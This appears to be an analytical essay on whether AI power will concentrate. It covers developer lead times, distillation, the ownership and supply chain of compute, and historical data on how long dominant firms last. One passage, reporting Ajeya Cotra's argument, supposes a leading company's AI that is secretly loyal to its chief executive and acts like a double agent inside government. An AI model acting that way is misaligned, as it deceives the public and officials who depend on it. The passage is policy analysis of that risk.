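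The leading companies are closer to one another. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, quotes October scores from Artificial Analysis of 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1 and the best models from OpenAI and Google. In December, Anthropic returned to the top of Raschka's comparison with Fable 5.2. A lead of a few points can disappear with a competitor's next release.

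A lag of some months does a follower little harm if its customers don't need the best model. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), this is because most corporate work doesn't require the smartest model. But OpenRouter is a skewed sample, because most people who use Claude don't go through it, as Epoch AI notes. Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight developers are always catching up. A leader that keeps opening new markets could make a lot of money even if it lost each one within a year.

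### Learning from the leader's model

Followers catch up partly by using the leader's own products. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the results. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve an Alibaba model. The teacher has to answer each question only once, because the developer can reuse the answer in training any number of times.

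Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. In July 2026 American officials raised Chinese companies' distillation of American models at talks in Chengdu, where Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. In September US authorities accused Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. One US official said the government believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

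According to a personal blog post, *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, the director of the White House science office accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but published no proof. Moonshot replied that the two releases were only 37 days apart, too little time to train such a model. That is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from Fable 5's answers from the start. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, because developers can add distilled data in the last stage of training.

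In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. In what it calls a weak estimate, an Epoch AI essay says distillation can make a follower's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold gain.

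The savings are much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics than for general ability. They also shrink as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

This allows a rough estimate of how much followers depend on access to the leader's output. Suppose distillation makes their compute go three times further. If the leader cut them off and their budgets stayed the same, they would have to wait until training methods in general needed a third as much compute. If the compute needed halves every eight months, that would take about 13 months. Budgets are growing, so the extra delay would be shorter, but it could still be longer than the whole lag that Raschka measured.

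In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities about five months later. Restricting the leading model therefore did not delay followers for long. But Zhipu might have learned from other strong models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in which AISI also saw a comparable jump in hacking ability in April. So this case doesn't show what would happen if every leading developer withheld its best model.

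Ideas, as well as outputs, spread to competitors. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several developers had their own within months. Once competitors know that something is possible, they know where to put their effort, and researchers take what they know to new employers. Leaders benefit from this too, because they can read what followers publish and offer researchers higher pay. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

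A follower can catch up with the leader by copying, but it needs a better idea to overtake. Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that such ideas come from many people experimenting independently. Japan's closely coordinated companies excelled at improving existing products but fell behind when innovation shifted towards software. The Soviet Union's planned technology city, Zelenograd, could not match Silicon Valley. If AGI requires a new approach, a small company might find it first. However, Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had far more compute than most of their rivals.

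A follower with an equally good model may also be unable to run it for everyone who wants to use it. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights partly solves this, since other companies can run the model on their own chips, but the follower then depends on those companies.

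### If AI does the research

All these measurements come from a period in which people did most AI research. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, debated whether one project might pull far ahead once that changes. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself could go from a small project to overwhelming superiority very quickly. Hanson thought AI would advance as most technologies do, through many modest innovations by many teams, and that these would spread before any one team could get far ahead.

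So far, the race between companies has looked more like what Hanson predicted. The lead has passed between several developers, and competitors have copied each breakthrough within months. Hanson also expected AI to consist of many specialised systems, often from separate suppliers. That prediction has held up less well, because a few general models now write code, prove theorems and answer legal questions. The speed of copying is little evidence for or against Yudkowsky's main claim, which is about what happens when AI speeds up its own development. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the advantage that leading developers got from using their own models in research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

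Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that one company could pull far ahead even from today's close race, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within a few months of one another. If a feedback loop in AI research makes progress much faster, each month will contain far more progress. A company three months ahead could then have a far more capable AI than its competitors.

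To put numbers on this, treat a developer's effective capability as a single quantity that grows by a factor G each year. A leader m months ahead then has an advantage of G^(m/12). For a three-month lead, with tenfold and then thousandfold growth a year:

10^(3/12) ≈ 1.8

1,000^(3/12) ≈ 5.6

A seven-month lead, the top of the range for cybersecurity, would give an advantage of about 3.8 at the slower rate and 56 at the faster one.

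At thousandfold growth, a competitor would have to cut its lag from three months to one to keep the leader's advantage down to a factor of 1.8. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long one training run might take, and a follower that needed that long could not keep up even if it understood the leader's methods on the day of release. The lag might also grow, because the leader would have the best AI researchers as well as the best product.

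On the other hand, an advantage of 5.6 may not be decisive. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with a tenth of the compute. The advantage would also be temporary if progress slowed, for example because developers ran short of chips. If the leader stalled, a follower three months behind would catch up about three months later. To stay ahead, the leader would need to use its advantage while it was large to gain something that competitors couldn't copy. Cotra's example is advanced weapons, which a company with exclusive use of a huge superintelligent workforce might develop fast enough to threaten the US military.

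That kind of exclusive use is possible because a developer doesn't have to release its best model. Raschka warns that companies may have reached a given score with private models well before they did so in public, so the measured lags may be too short. Competitors also can't distil an unreleased model. A developer normally gives up revenue by holding a model back, but if competition makes margins as thin as in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, it gives up very little profit and may do better to use the model for its own research.

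Cotra also considers what would happen if the leader sold its best AI. If nobody else's systems were good enough to defend against it, the police and the army would have to use the leader's AI to protect themselves from its misuse. If that AI were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would be in the hands of systems that Cotra compares to foreign double agents.

One remedy would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange, and that a tighter race would leave developers less time to make sure they can control their AI. Cotra is more interested in two rules. The first would require a company to offer any model it uses internally for sale to anyone. Competitors could then use the leader's best AI in their own research, and probably distil it too, which would directly reduce the leader's advantage. The second would require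 companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise. The leader could then stay as far ahead as before, but would have less freedom to use its lead against everyone else. Both rules would need a third party to check compliance.

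## Whether computing power will stay concentrated

A developer that reserves its best model for its own research still needs chips to run it, and every competitor needs chips to catch up. If a few companies or countries control most of the world's compute, they can largely decide who can compete.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google has the most, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Because chips differ greatly in speed, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

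In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 0.6 million, for a total of about 6.1 million. Roughly 16 million were running worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so these five developers used a little under 40%. Much of the rest ran other things, such as the algorithms that choose what people see on Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use.

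The share of the top two is rising. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and both kept growing at OpenAI's pace, their share after five years would be

0.2 × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 0.84

Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but it shows that the two companies could run out of other people's compute to take over within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world makes chips.

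MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the United States' share of the most advanced AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at less than 5%. These shares are rough. American companies build some of their data centres abroad, so the shares depend on whether one counts by owner or by location, and nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have brought into China.

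The supply chain behind the data centres is even more concentrated. Nvidia has over 80% of the market for AI chips, by MUFG's figures. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of it.

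### The largest data centres

The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Between then and May 2026, the lead changed seven times among Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Computing power stayed concentrated despite these changes because only very rich companies took part. The largest data centre is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and Meta expects to have one more than twice as large by 2028.

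*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares Colossus 2 with one of the largest sites in China, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to find the size and number of the cooling units on each building, which show roughly how much heat the building can get rid of and so how much electricity its computers can use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with about three quarters of the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model.

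The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of Colossus 2, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 (3% to 13%). The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026), except for compute per megawatt, which follows from the others.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for the computers | 170 MW | 946 MW |
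| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Compute per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Projected compute | 141,000 (early 2028) | 1,824,000 (early 2027) |

For the same amount of compute, Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity and capital as Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but that doesn't help with the capital. However, comparing single sites probably exaggerates the gap between the countries. Colossus 2 has 14 times the compute of Horinger, but in MUFG's figures the United States has only five times as much as China.

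### Why compute concentrates

The most obvious reason computing power might stay concentrated is the capital required. Colossus 2 has cost about as much as a large country spends on its armed forces in a year, and Epoch AI expects the total to reach $58 billion by early 2027. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of world GDP.

Large owners can also keep their chips busier. Suppose a customer needs 100 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 30. To cover its needs in all but the busiest periods (two standard deviations above the average), it has to own 160 chips. A cloud company with a hundred such customers needs 10,000 chips on average. If the customers' needs vary independently, the standard deviation of their combined need is 30 × √100 = 300, so the company has to own only 10,600 chips. Spare capacity falls from 60% of average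 need to 6%. Real customers tend to be busy at the same times of day, which makes the saving smaller.

Large companies also have an advantage in designing chips. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, which it designs for its own use, and it can spread the design cost over millions of them. A company that needs only ten thousand chips has to buy someone else's. When memory or manufacturing capacity is short, suppliers also have good reason to favour customers who can commit to very large orders years in advance.

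Renting offsets some of the effect of this concentration. Anthropic could not have built data centres on this scale when it was founded, but it could rent them from Amazon and Google, both of which develop competing models. Developers can therefore compete a lot even if only a few companies own the data centres, as long as those companies are willing to rent to their rivals.

### What pulls the other way

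AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). This lets more people afford any given amount of compute. But prices fall equally for large and small buyers, so cheaper chips don't narrow the gap between them.

Nvidia also faces more competition. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The success of TPUs spreads power among chip designers. But manufacturing stays as concentrated as before, because TSMC makes TPUs too, and ownership may become more concentrated, because Google was already the largest owner of compute.

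Huawei is a more serious alternative because it is trying to do without the American-led supply chain. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. Analysts at Bernstein expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That leaves Huawei with a large market and few foreign competitors. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at a site in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026).

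Huawei's biggest shortage is memory. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's projected advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times, so its lead in total computing output shrinks only from about 200 times to about 100 times. Chinese chips also run on software that is buggier and less well documented than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips where they can get them.

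Export controls therefore concentrate compute in the United States for now but encourage its spread in the long run. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. But if China can't buy chips, it has a strong reason to learn to make them, and a second complete supply chain would be much harder for anyone to cut off.

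Electricity limits how much compute a company can put in one place. xAI's Colossus 2 uses nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, the two Colossus sites rely mainly on their own gas turbines and batteries, and only the older one has a grid connection. xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Where the grid can't supply enough power and regulators can't approve alternatives quickly enough, companies have to build elsewhere. Their data centres are then spread over more places, but one company can still own them all. Ownership spreads only if somebody else controls the electricity. For example, the Emirati company G42 is building a site in the United Arab Emirates for OpenAI's use. Epoch AI expects it to hold 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028.

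### Three measures of compute

Claims that AI is getting cheaper and that it is getting more expensive are often both right, because they refer to different amounts of compute.

The compute needed to reach a fixed capability is falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives one researcher's best guess that it falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. An older estimate, that the required compute halves every eight months, amounts to 2.8-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. Estimates differ this much because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and because few tests stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones.

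Smaller developers may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various improvements from the past decade. Together, the improvements cut the compute required by less than tenfold, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the transformer, whose advantage over the design it replaced grows with the size of the training run. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

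The paper concludes that better algorithms have helped developers with a lot of compute more than developers with little. The inference is reasonable, but it extrapolates from tiny models to ones trained with around 100,000 times more compute. It also leaves out improvements in training data, which may explain much of the recent progress. Developers who are behind can partly copy those improvements through distillation.

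According to Epoch AI, the compute needed to train a model as good as the best has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training one has grown about 3.5-fold a year.

The compute needed to serve users depends on how much they use models and how efficiently those models run. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Demand has grown even faster. OpenAI's total compute rose about 4.5-fold in 2025. Half of it served users, a larger share than the year before, so the compute used for this more than quadrupled. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. Moonshot turned away new subscribers because it didn't have enough compute to serve users.

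A capability can spread widely while the frontier becomes more exclusive. Take a model that costs $1 billion to train and is the best in the world today. Suppose the compute needed to match it falls tenfold a year and chips become 1.49 times cheaper for the same work. After two years, matching it costs

$1 billion / (10 × 1.49)² ≈ $4.5 million

which many universities could afford. Meanwhile, the cost of training the best model in the world has grown to

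$1 billion × 3.5² ≈ $12 billion

and perhaps ten companies could pay that. With a twofold fall instead of a tenfold one, matching the old model would cost about $113 million, still far less than it did originally.

These sums cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it or the chips needed to serve customers. They also don't show which of the two models matters more, because that depends on what they are used for. If the older model can design a new drug, everyone who has it can do the same, whatever the leader is doing. But if two armies or trading firms are competing, the one with the older model may lose however good that model is.

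### From mainframes to personal computers to the cloud

In 1953 the computer scientist Herbert Grosch proposed that a computer's power grows with the square of its price. A machine that cost ten times as much would do a hundred times the work, so each calculation would cost a tenth as much. Under Grosch's law it made sense to build a few very large computers and share them. In the 1960s IBM sold most of the world's mainframes, smaller organisations rented time on machines they could not afford to buy, and some people expected computing to become a utility like electricity.

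The microprocessor ended this. From 1971, manufacturers could put an entire processor on one chip, and once they were making millions of these chips, calculations became cheaper on small computers than on mainframes. Within about twenty years, most office desks had computers, and in 1993 IBM lost $8 billion.

Control over computing spread much less than the computers did. IBM had bought the processor for its personal computer from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both companies could also sell to IBM's competitors. By the late 1990s Microsoft's software ran on about nine in ten personal computers.

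Then much of the work moved back to central computers. Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006, after fast internet connections had made it practical to use a machine hundreds of miles away. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now the three largest cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

This history is good evidence against assuming that computing always becomes more centralised, or always less. It also shows that economies of scale can seem permanent and still disappear within a generation. There have been only two reversals, each with its own cause, so they don't show that computing alternates regularly or that AI must move towards small machines next.

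The personal computer also had an advantage that local AI may lack, because everyday tasks like typing a letter take only so much computing power. An office with a mainframe did not write better letters than one with a cheap desktop. AI would follow the same path if most people came to need only a fixed level of intelligence that a cheap machine could provide. But where people use AI to compete with one another, they may always want more intelligence than they have.

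The evidence on whether dominant companies get replaced is also mixed. IBM lost its dominance when the technology changed, but Microsoft kept much of its own when computing moved to the cloud.

### What indefinite concentration would require

Owning most of today's chips would not keep anyone dominant for long. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, then in three years the chips that exist today will make up only

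1 / 2.5³ ≈ 0.064

or about 6% of it. A company that owned every AI chip in the world and bought no more would soon be a minor player. To stay dominant, it would have to outbuy everyone else year after year, or control the factories that make the chips.

For computing power to stay concentrated, staying at the frontier would also have to remain too expensive for most competitors, and worth the expense for those who can afford it. Epoch AI doubts that frontier compute can keep growing fourfold a year. Once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's compute, they would have to more than double a trillion-dollar budget every year to keep up that pace, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If the frontier slowed down while algorithms kept improving, followers could afford to get closer. But AGI could provide that economic growth, for example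 by building chip factories and power stations with little human labour. The owners of the most compute would then be well placed to reinvest.

The dominant company would also have to keep any independent supply chain from maturing. Huawei is far behind, but the company's lead would have to last indefinitely, so Huawei would have decades to catch up. The company would have to survive every change as disruptive as the microprocessor, whether by inventing the new technology itself, buying whoever did, or preventing anyone else from using it.

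Finally, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States each have legal authority over an essential part of the current supply chain. One company could stay dominant only if all three kept allowing it, or if it became powerful enough not to need their permission.

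## How long dominant companies have stayed dominant

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall compared companies to trees in a forest and wrote that, whatever their size, "sooner or later age tells on them all". By 1910, after a wave of mergers had produced far larger companies, he thought this was no longer true, since vast joint-stock companies "often stagnate, but do not readily die". Economists have since collected enough records to test both claims.

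### Ordinary listed companies

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born in the year it first reported sales in their database, which could be long after its founding, and as dead in the year it stopped reporting them. The hazard rate was roughly constant, so a company that had been listed for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten.

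The half-life depends on how one treats the nearly 7,000 companies that were still alive when the data ended. Leaving them out gives seven years, which is too low because it excludes many of the companies that lasted longest. Methods that include them give between ten and twelve. At ten years, half a century is five half-lives:

(1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.031

So about 3% of companies would last 50 years.

That figure is less secure than the half-life. One of the curves that Daepp and colleagues fitted to the data levels off instead of falling to zero. The share of companies that have died after t years is

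M(t) = 0.925 × (1 − e^(−0.074t))

In this model, half of the companies are gone after 10.5 years, much as before, but about 10% remain after 50 years and 7.5% never die. The 7.5% can't be taken literally, because it partly reflects the data ending after 60 years. Still, Daepp and colleagues took the model's better fit as a sign that more companies live extremely long than a constant hazard rate would predict. If any company achieved lock-in, it would be among these exceptions, but we have the least data on them.

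"Death" also covers very different events. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of deaths, and bankruptcies and liquidations for only 8%. Most of the rest were companies that left the stock exchange or disappeared for reasons the database doesn't specify. If two companies that each have 20% of a market merge, that counts as one death, but the merged company has 40%. Nearly half of the turnover in the study may therefore have increased concentration.

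A ten-year half-life means a hazard rate of about 6.9% a year. By a rough calculation, if mergers stopped and nothing else changed, the rate would fall to 3.8% and the half-life would rise to 18 years. If companies disappeared only through recorded bankruptcy or liquidation, the half-life would be about 125 years. The half-life for outright failure is probably between 18 and 125 years, because some of the unexplained exits must have been failures.

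### The giants of 1912

Few of those companies were ever dominant. To find out what happens to dominant companies, Hannah (1999), in *Marshall's "Trees" and the Global "Forest"*, traced the world's 100 largest mining and manufacturing companies of 1912, by stock market value, to 1995. Hannah explains that looking at the ages of today's giants would be misleading. Many of them could be old even if most giants die, because old companies that used to be small may have grown to replace the ones that died.

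By then, 48 of the hundred companies had disappeared and 52 were still independent. Only 28 of those 52 were larger than in 1912, after adjusting for the rise in US share prices, and 19 were still among the world's hundred largest industrial companies. Of the original hundred, 29 had at some point gone through bankruptcy, liquidation, nationalisation or an extensive break-up. The median company ended at 40% of its 1912 size, with acquired companies valued at their purchase price.

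U.S. Steel, the largest company on the list, had 221,025 workers in 1912 and later shrank to about a tenth of its relative size. Central Leather went into liquidation in 1952. Procter & Gamble grew eightfold, and Burmah Oil, whose successors include BP, grew ninefold.

Being in a growing industry helped companies but did not guarantee their success. Oil companies nearly quadrupled in size on average, while coal companies lost four fifths of theirs. In electrical engineering, General Electric grew almost fivefold, but its German rival AEG had lost about 70% of its relative size by the time Daimler-Benz bought it in 1985. An investor who had correctly predicted in 1912 that electricity would transform the economy could therefore still have picked a company that declined. Hannah found more variation within most industries than between industries.

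Hannah's explanation is that successful companies attract imitators. Patents gave limited protection, prospectors found new mines and oil wells, and competitors copied the leaders' methods of production and management. Where copying was difficult, a change in technology or demand could make the original advantage worthless.

Marshall was partly right both times. Of the 100 giants, 48 disappeared within 83 years. If the risk of disappearing was the same every year, that implies a half-life of about 88 years, compared with about seven for English joint-stock companies when he first wrote. But only 19 of the giants were still in the top hundred. On the same assumption, that implies a half-life of 35 years for staying in the top hundred, or a 2% risk of dropping out each year. The other 33 companies still existed but were no longer among the hundred largest.

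### Concentration rose anyway

Even if large companies usually decline, the United States economy has become more concentrated over time. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, reconstructed the size distribution of American corporations from a century of tax statistics. Between the early 1930s and 2018, the share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1% of corporations rose from 70% to 97%, and the share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%.

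The top 0.1% of corporations grew from fewer than 500 companies in 1930 to almost 6,000 in 2010, as the total number of corporations rose from about 463,000 to 5.8 million. To check that this growth didn't produce their result, Kwon and colleagues also followed fixed numbers of companies, such as the largest 500 manufacturers or the largest 5,000 businesses overall, and found similar trends. In older records, the hundred largest manufacturers' share of manufacturing assets rose from around 20% in 1909 to over 50% by the 1970s. But studies of only the top twenty or so companies tend to find weaker trends, so the evidence is better for the rise of large companies in general than for the rise of a few giants.

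The concentration figures also don't measure market power. A national chain that opens shops in many towns raises national concentration, but it may give each town more choice. Profit as a share of sales fell from the 1940s to the 1980s and then rose only slightly, whereas one might expect it to have risen with concentration if large companies had kept gaining power over prices.

Concentration rose fastest in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale after that. Yueran Ma's abstract for an earlier version of the study, on the University of Hong Kong's website, linked the timing to each industry's investment in research and information technology. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) found that sales and profits also became more concentrated over the past century in other market economies, so American policy can't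 be the whole explanation. Employment mostly did not become more concentrated, which again fits Canbäck's view of headcount as the limit.

Most of the largest American companies did not stay on top as concentration rose. *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) compares the 388 largest American industrial companies of 1955 with the 388 largest of 2018. Only 21% of the 1955 companies were still on the list. Companies on the 2018 list had bought another 21%, and foreign companies had bought 22%. Nine of the 50 largest retailers and wholesalers of the mid-1950s remained in the top 50.

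The half-lives below assume a constant hazard rate in each group.

| Companies | Period | What counts as lasting | Share that lasted | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's 100 largest industrials | 1912–1995 | Still independent | 52% | 88 years |
| World's 100 largest industrials | 1912–1995 | Still in the top 100 | 19% | 35 years |
| 388 largest US industrials | 1955–2018 | Still in the top 388 | 21% | 28 years |
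| 50 largest US retailers and wholesalers | 1950s–2018 | Still in the top 50 | 18% | 25 years |

While four fifths of the leading manufacturers lost their places, the share of manufacturing assets held by the top 1% of companies rose from 70% to 95%. In retail and wholesale, it rose from 44% to 86%. The leading manufacturers lost their dominance within a few decades, as people who expect AI companies to decline would predict, but other large companies replaced them, and small companies as a group ended up with a smaller share of assets.

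### A generation that stayed on top

Ma and colleagues also looked up the founding dates of the largest American industrial companies in 1917, 1955 and 2018. They found that the dates cluster between about 1880 and 1920 for all three years, and they call the companies founded in that period a "special generation". The median company was 30 years old in 1917, 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018.

The generation of companies founded between 1880 and 1920 stayed at the top much better than its individual members did. It accounted for 137 of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, but only 50 of those had already been at the top in 1955. The other 87, including Xerox, Harley-Davidson and the steelmaker Nucor, got there later. The study's counts by decade show that about 24% of the 1955 leaders from this generation were still at the top in 2018, against about 18% of the other leaders. Belonging to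 the generation was an advantage, but about three-quarters of its 1955 leaders still lost their place, so they had not locked in their power.

No single generation of companies stayed dominant in retail. Most of the largest retailers of the 1950s were founded around 1900, while most of the largest in 2018 were founded between the 1960s and the 1980s. About the same share of leading companies lost their places in retail as in manufacturing, but in retail much younger companies replaced them.

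Ma and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which a company's productivity depends on the quality it starts with, on luck and on experience. In the late nineteenth century, a new technology that uses more capital allows good companies to grow much larger. Only new companies can adopt it, because existing ones find it too hard to reorganise. The cost of adopting it falls from 27,000 units of labour in 1860 to 8,000 in 1899, then stays there. Even the lower figure is almost 900 times as much labour as the median company employs, so only the most promising newcomers adopt the technology. Many new companies enter while the cost is falling. Once it stops falling, later generations contain fewer companies because the market has less room for them.

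Early adopters also learn by doing. Each year of experience raises a company's productivity by about 0.3%, and competitors can't copy what it has learned. This seems far too little to matter for a century, but the new technology magnifies it. In the model, a company's size is proportional to

productivity^(1/(1 − θ − α))

where θ (0.64) measures how much output depends on labour and α how much it depends on capital. With the old technology α is zero, and with the new one it is 0.144. A hundred years' more experience makes a company about 1.35 times as productive. If two companies are otherwise alike, the older one is then larger by a factor of

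1.35^2.8 ≈ 2.3 with the old technology

1.35^4.6 ≈ 4.0 with the new one

When Ma and colleagues removed learning from the model, the companies from around 1900 were no longer the largest group by 2018. When they made the adoption cost fall over a hundred years instead of forty, the newcomers arrived too gradually to form a special generation. That may be why Britain, unlike Germany, has no such generation. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that British companies were slow to adopt modern production and management.

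They also tested two other explanations. Fast market growth would have favoured companies from the 1960s, since American manufacturing grew quickly until about 1970. Rising barriers to entry would have protected companies from before 1880 as well. In the model, enough turnover to remove those older companies would also have removed almost all of the 1955 leaders by 2018.

Ma and colleagues chose the model's numbers partly to match the ages of the leading companies, so its accuracy on ages is unsurprising. More impressively, the model also roughly reproduces how many leaders of 1955 were still leaders in 2018, a figure they did not use to fit it. In the model, the special generation is still visible 250 years after the new technology arrives, a prediction nobody can check yet.

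The model fits retail best with almost no learning, so a retailer gains little from having started early. Ma and colleagues suggest that improvements may be hard to spread across hundreds of shops, or that competitors can easily copy them.

### Is AI more like manufacturing or retail?

According to Ma and colleagues, a special generation appears when a new technology brings economies of scale, is cheap enough for new companies to adopt, and takes organisations time to learn.

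AI has the economies of scale, but it is less clear whether it favours new companies. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which suggests that an older company can find it hard to reorganise around a new technology. But Google has remained a leading developer, whereas in the model existing companies can't adopt the new technology at all.

Adoption costs are also mixed evidence on whether dominance would last. The cost of matching a given AI model keeps falling, which lets new competitors in year after year, as in the version of the theoretical model where no special generation forms. But the cost of training the best AI model keeps rising. If only the best model matters, startups may have only a short time to join the leaders, and today's developers could become the equivalent of the manufacturers of 1900.

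Learning in AI has so far worked more like learning in retail, because followers copy the leaders within months. This could change if developers reserve their best models for their own research, since competitors would find it much harder to copy what those developers learned. Gains of 0.3% a year were enough to keep a generation of manufacturers prominent for a century, so even modest gains from learning could matter if they accumulated for long enough.

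Ma and colleagues think it will take several more decades to tell whether the companies of the computer revolution are another special generation. Large service companies, which include many technology companies, may offer an early clue. Their median age rose by 12 years, from 31 in 1995 to 43 in 2018. It would have risen by 23 years if the same generation of companies had stayed in place, and not at all if new companies had kept replacing old ones at a steady rate.

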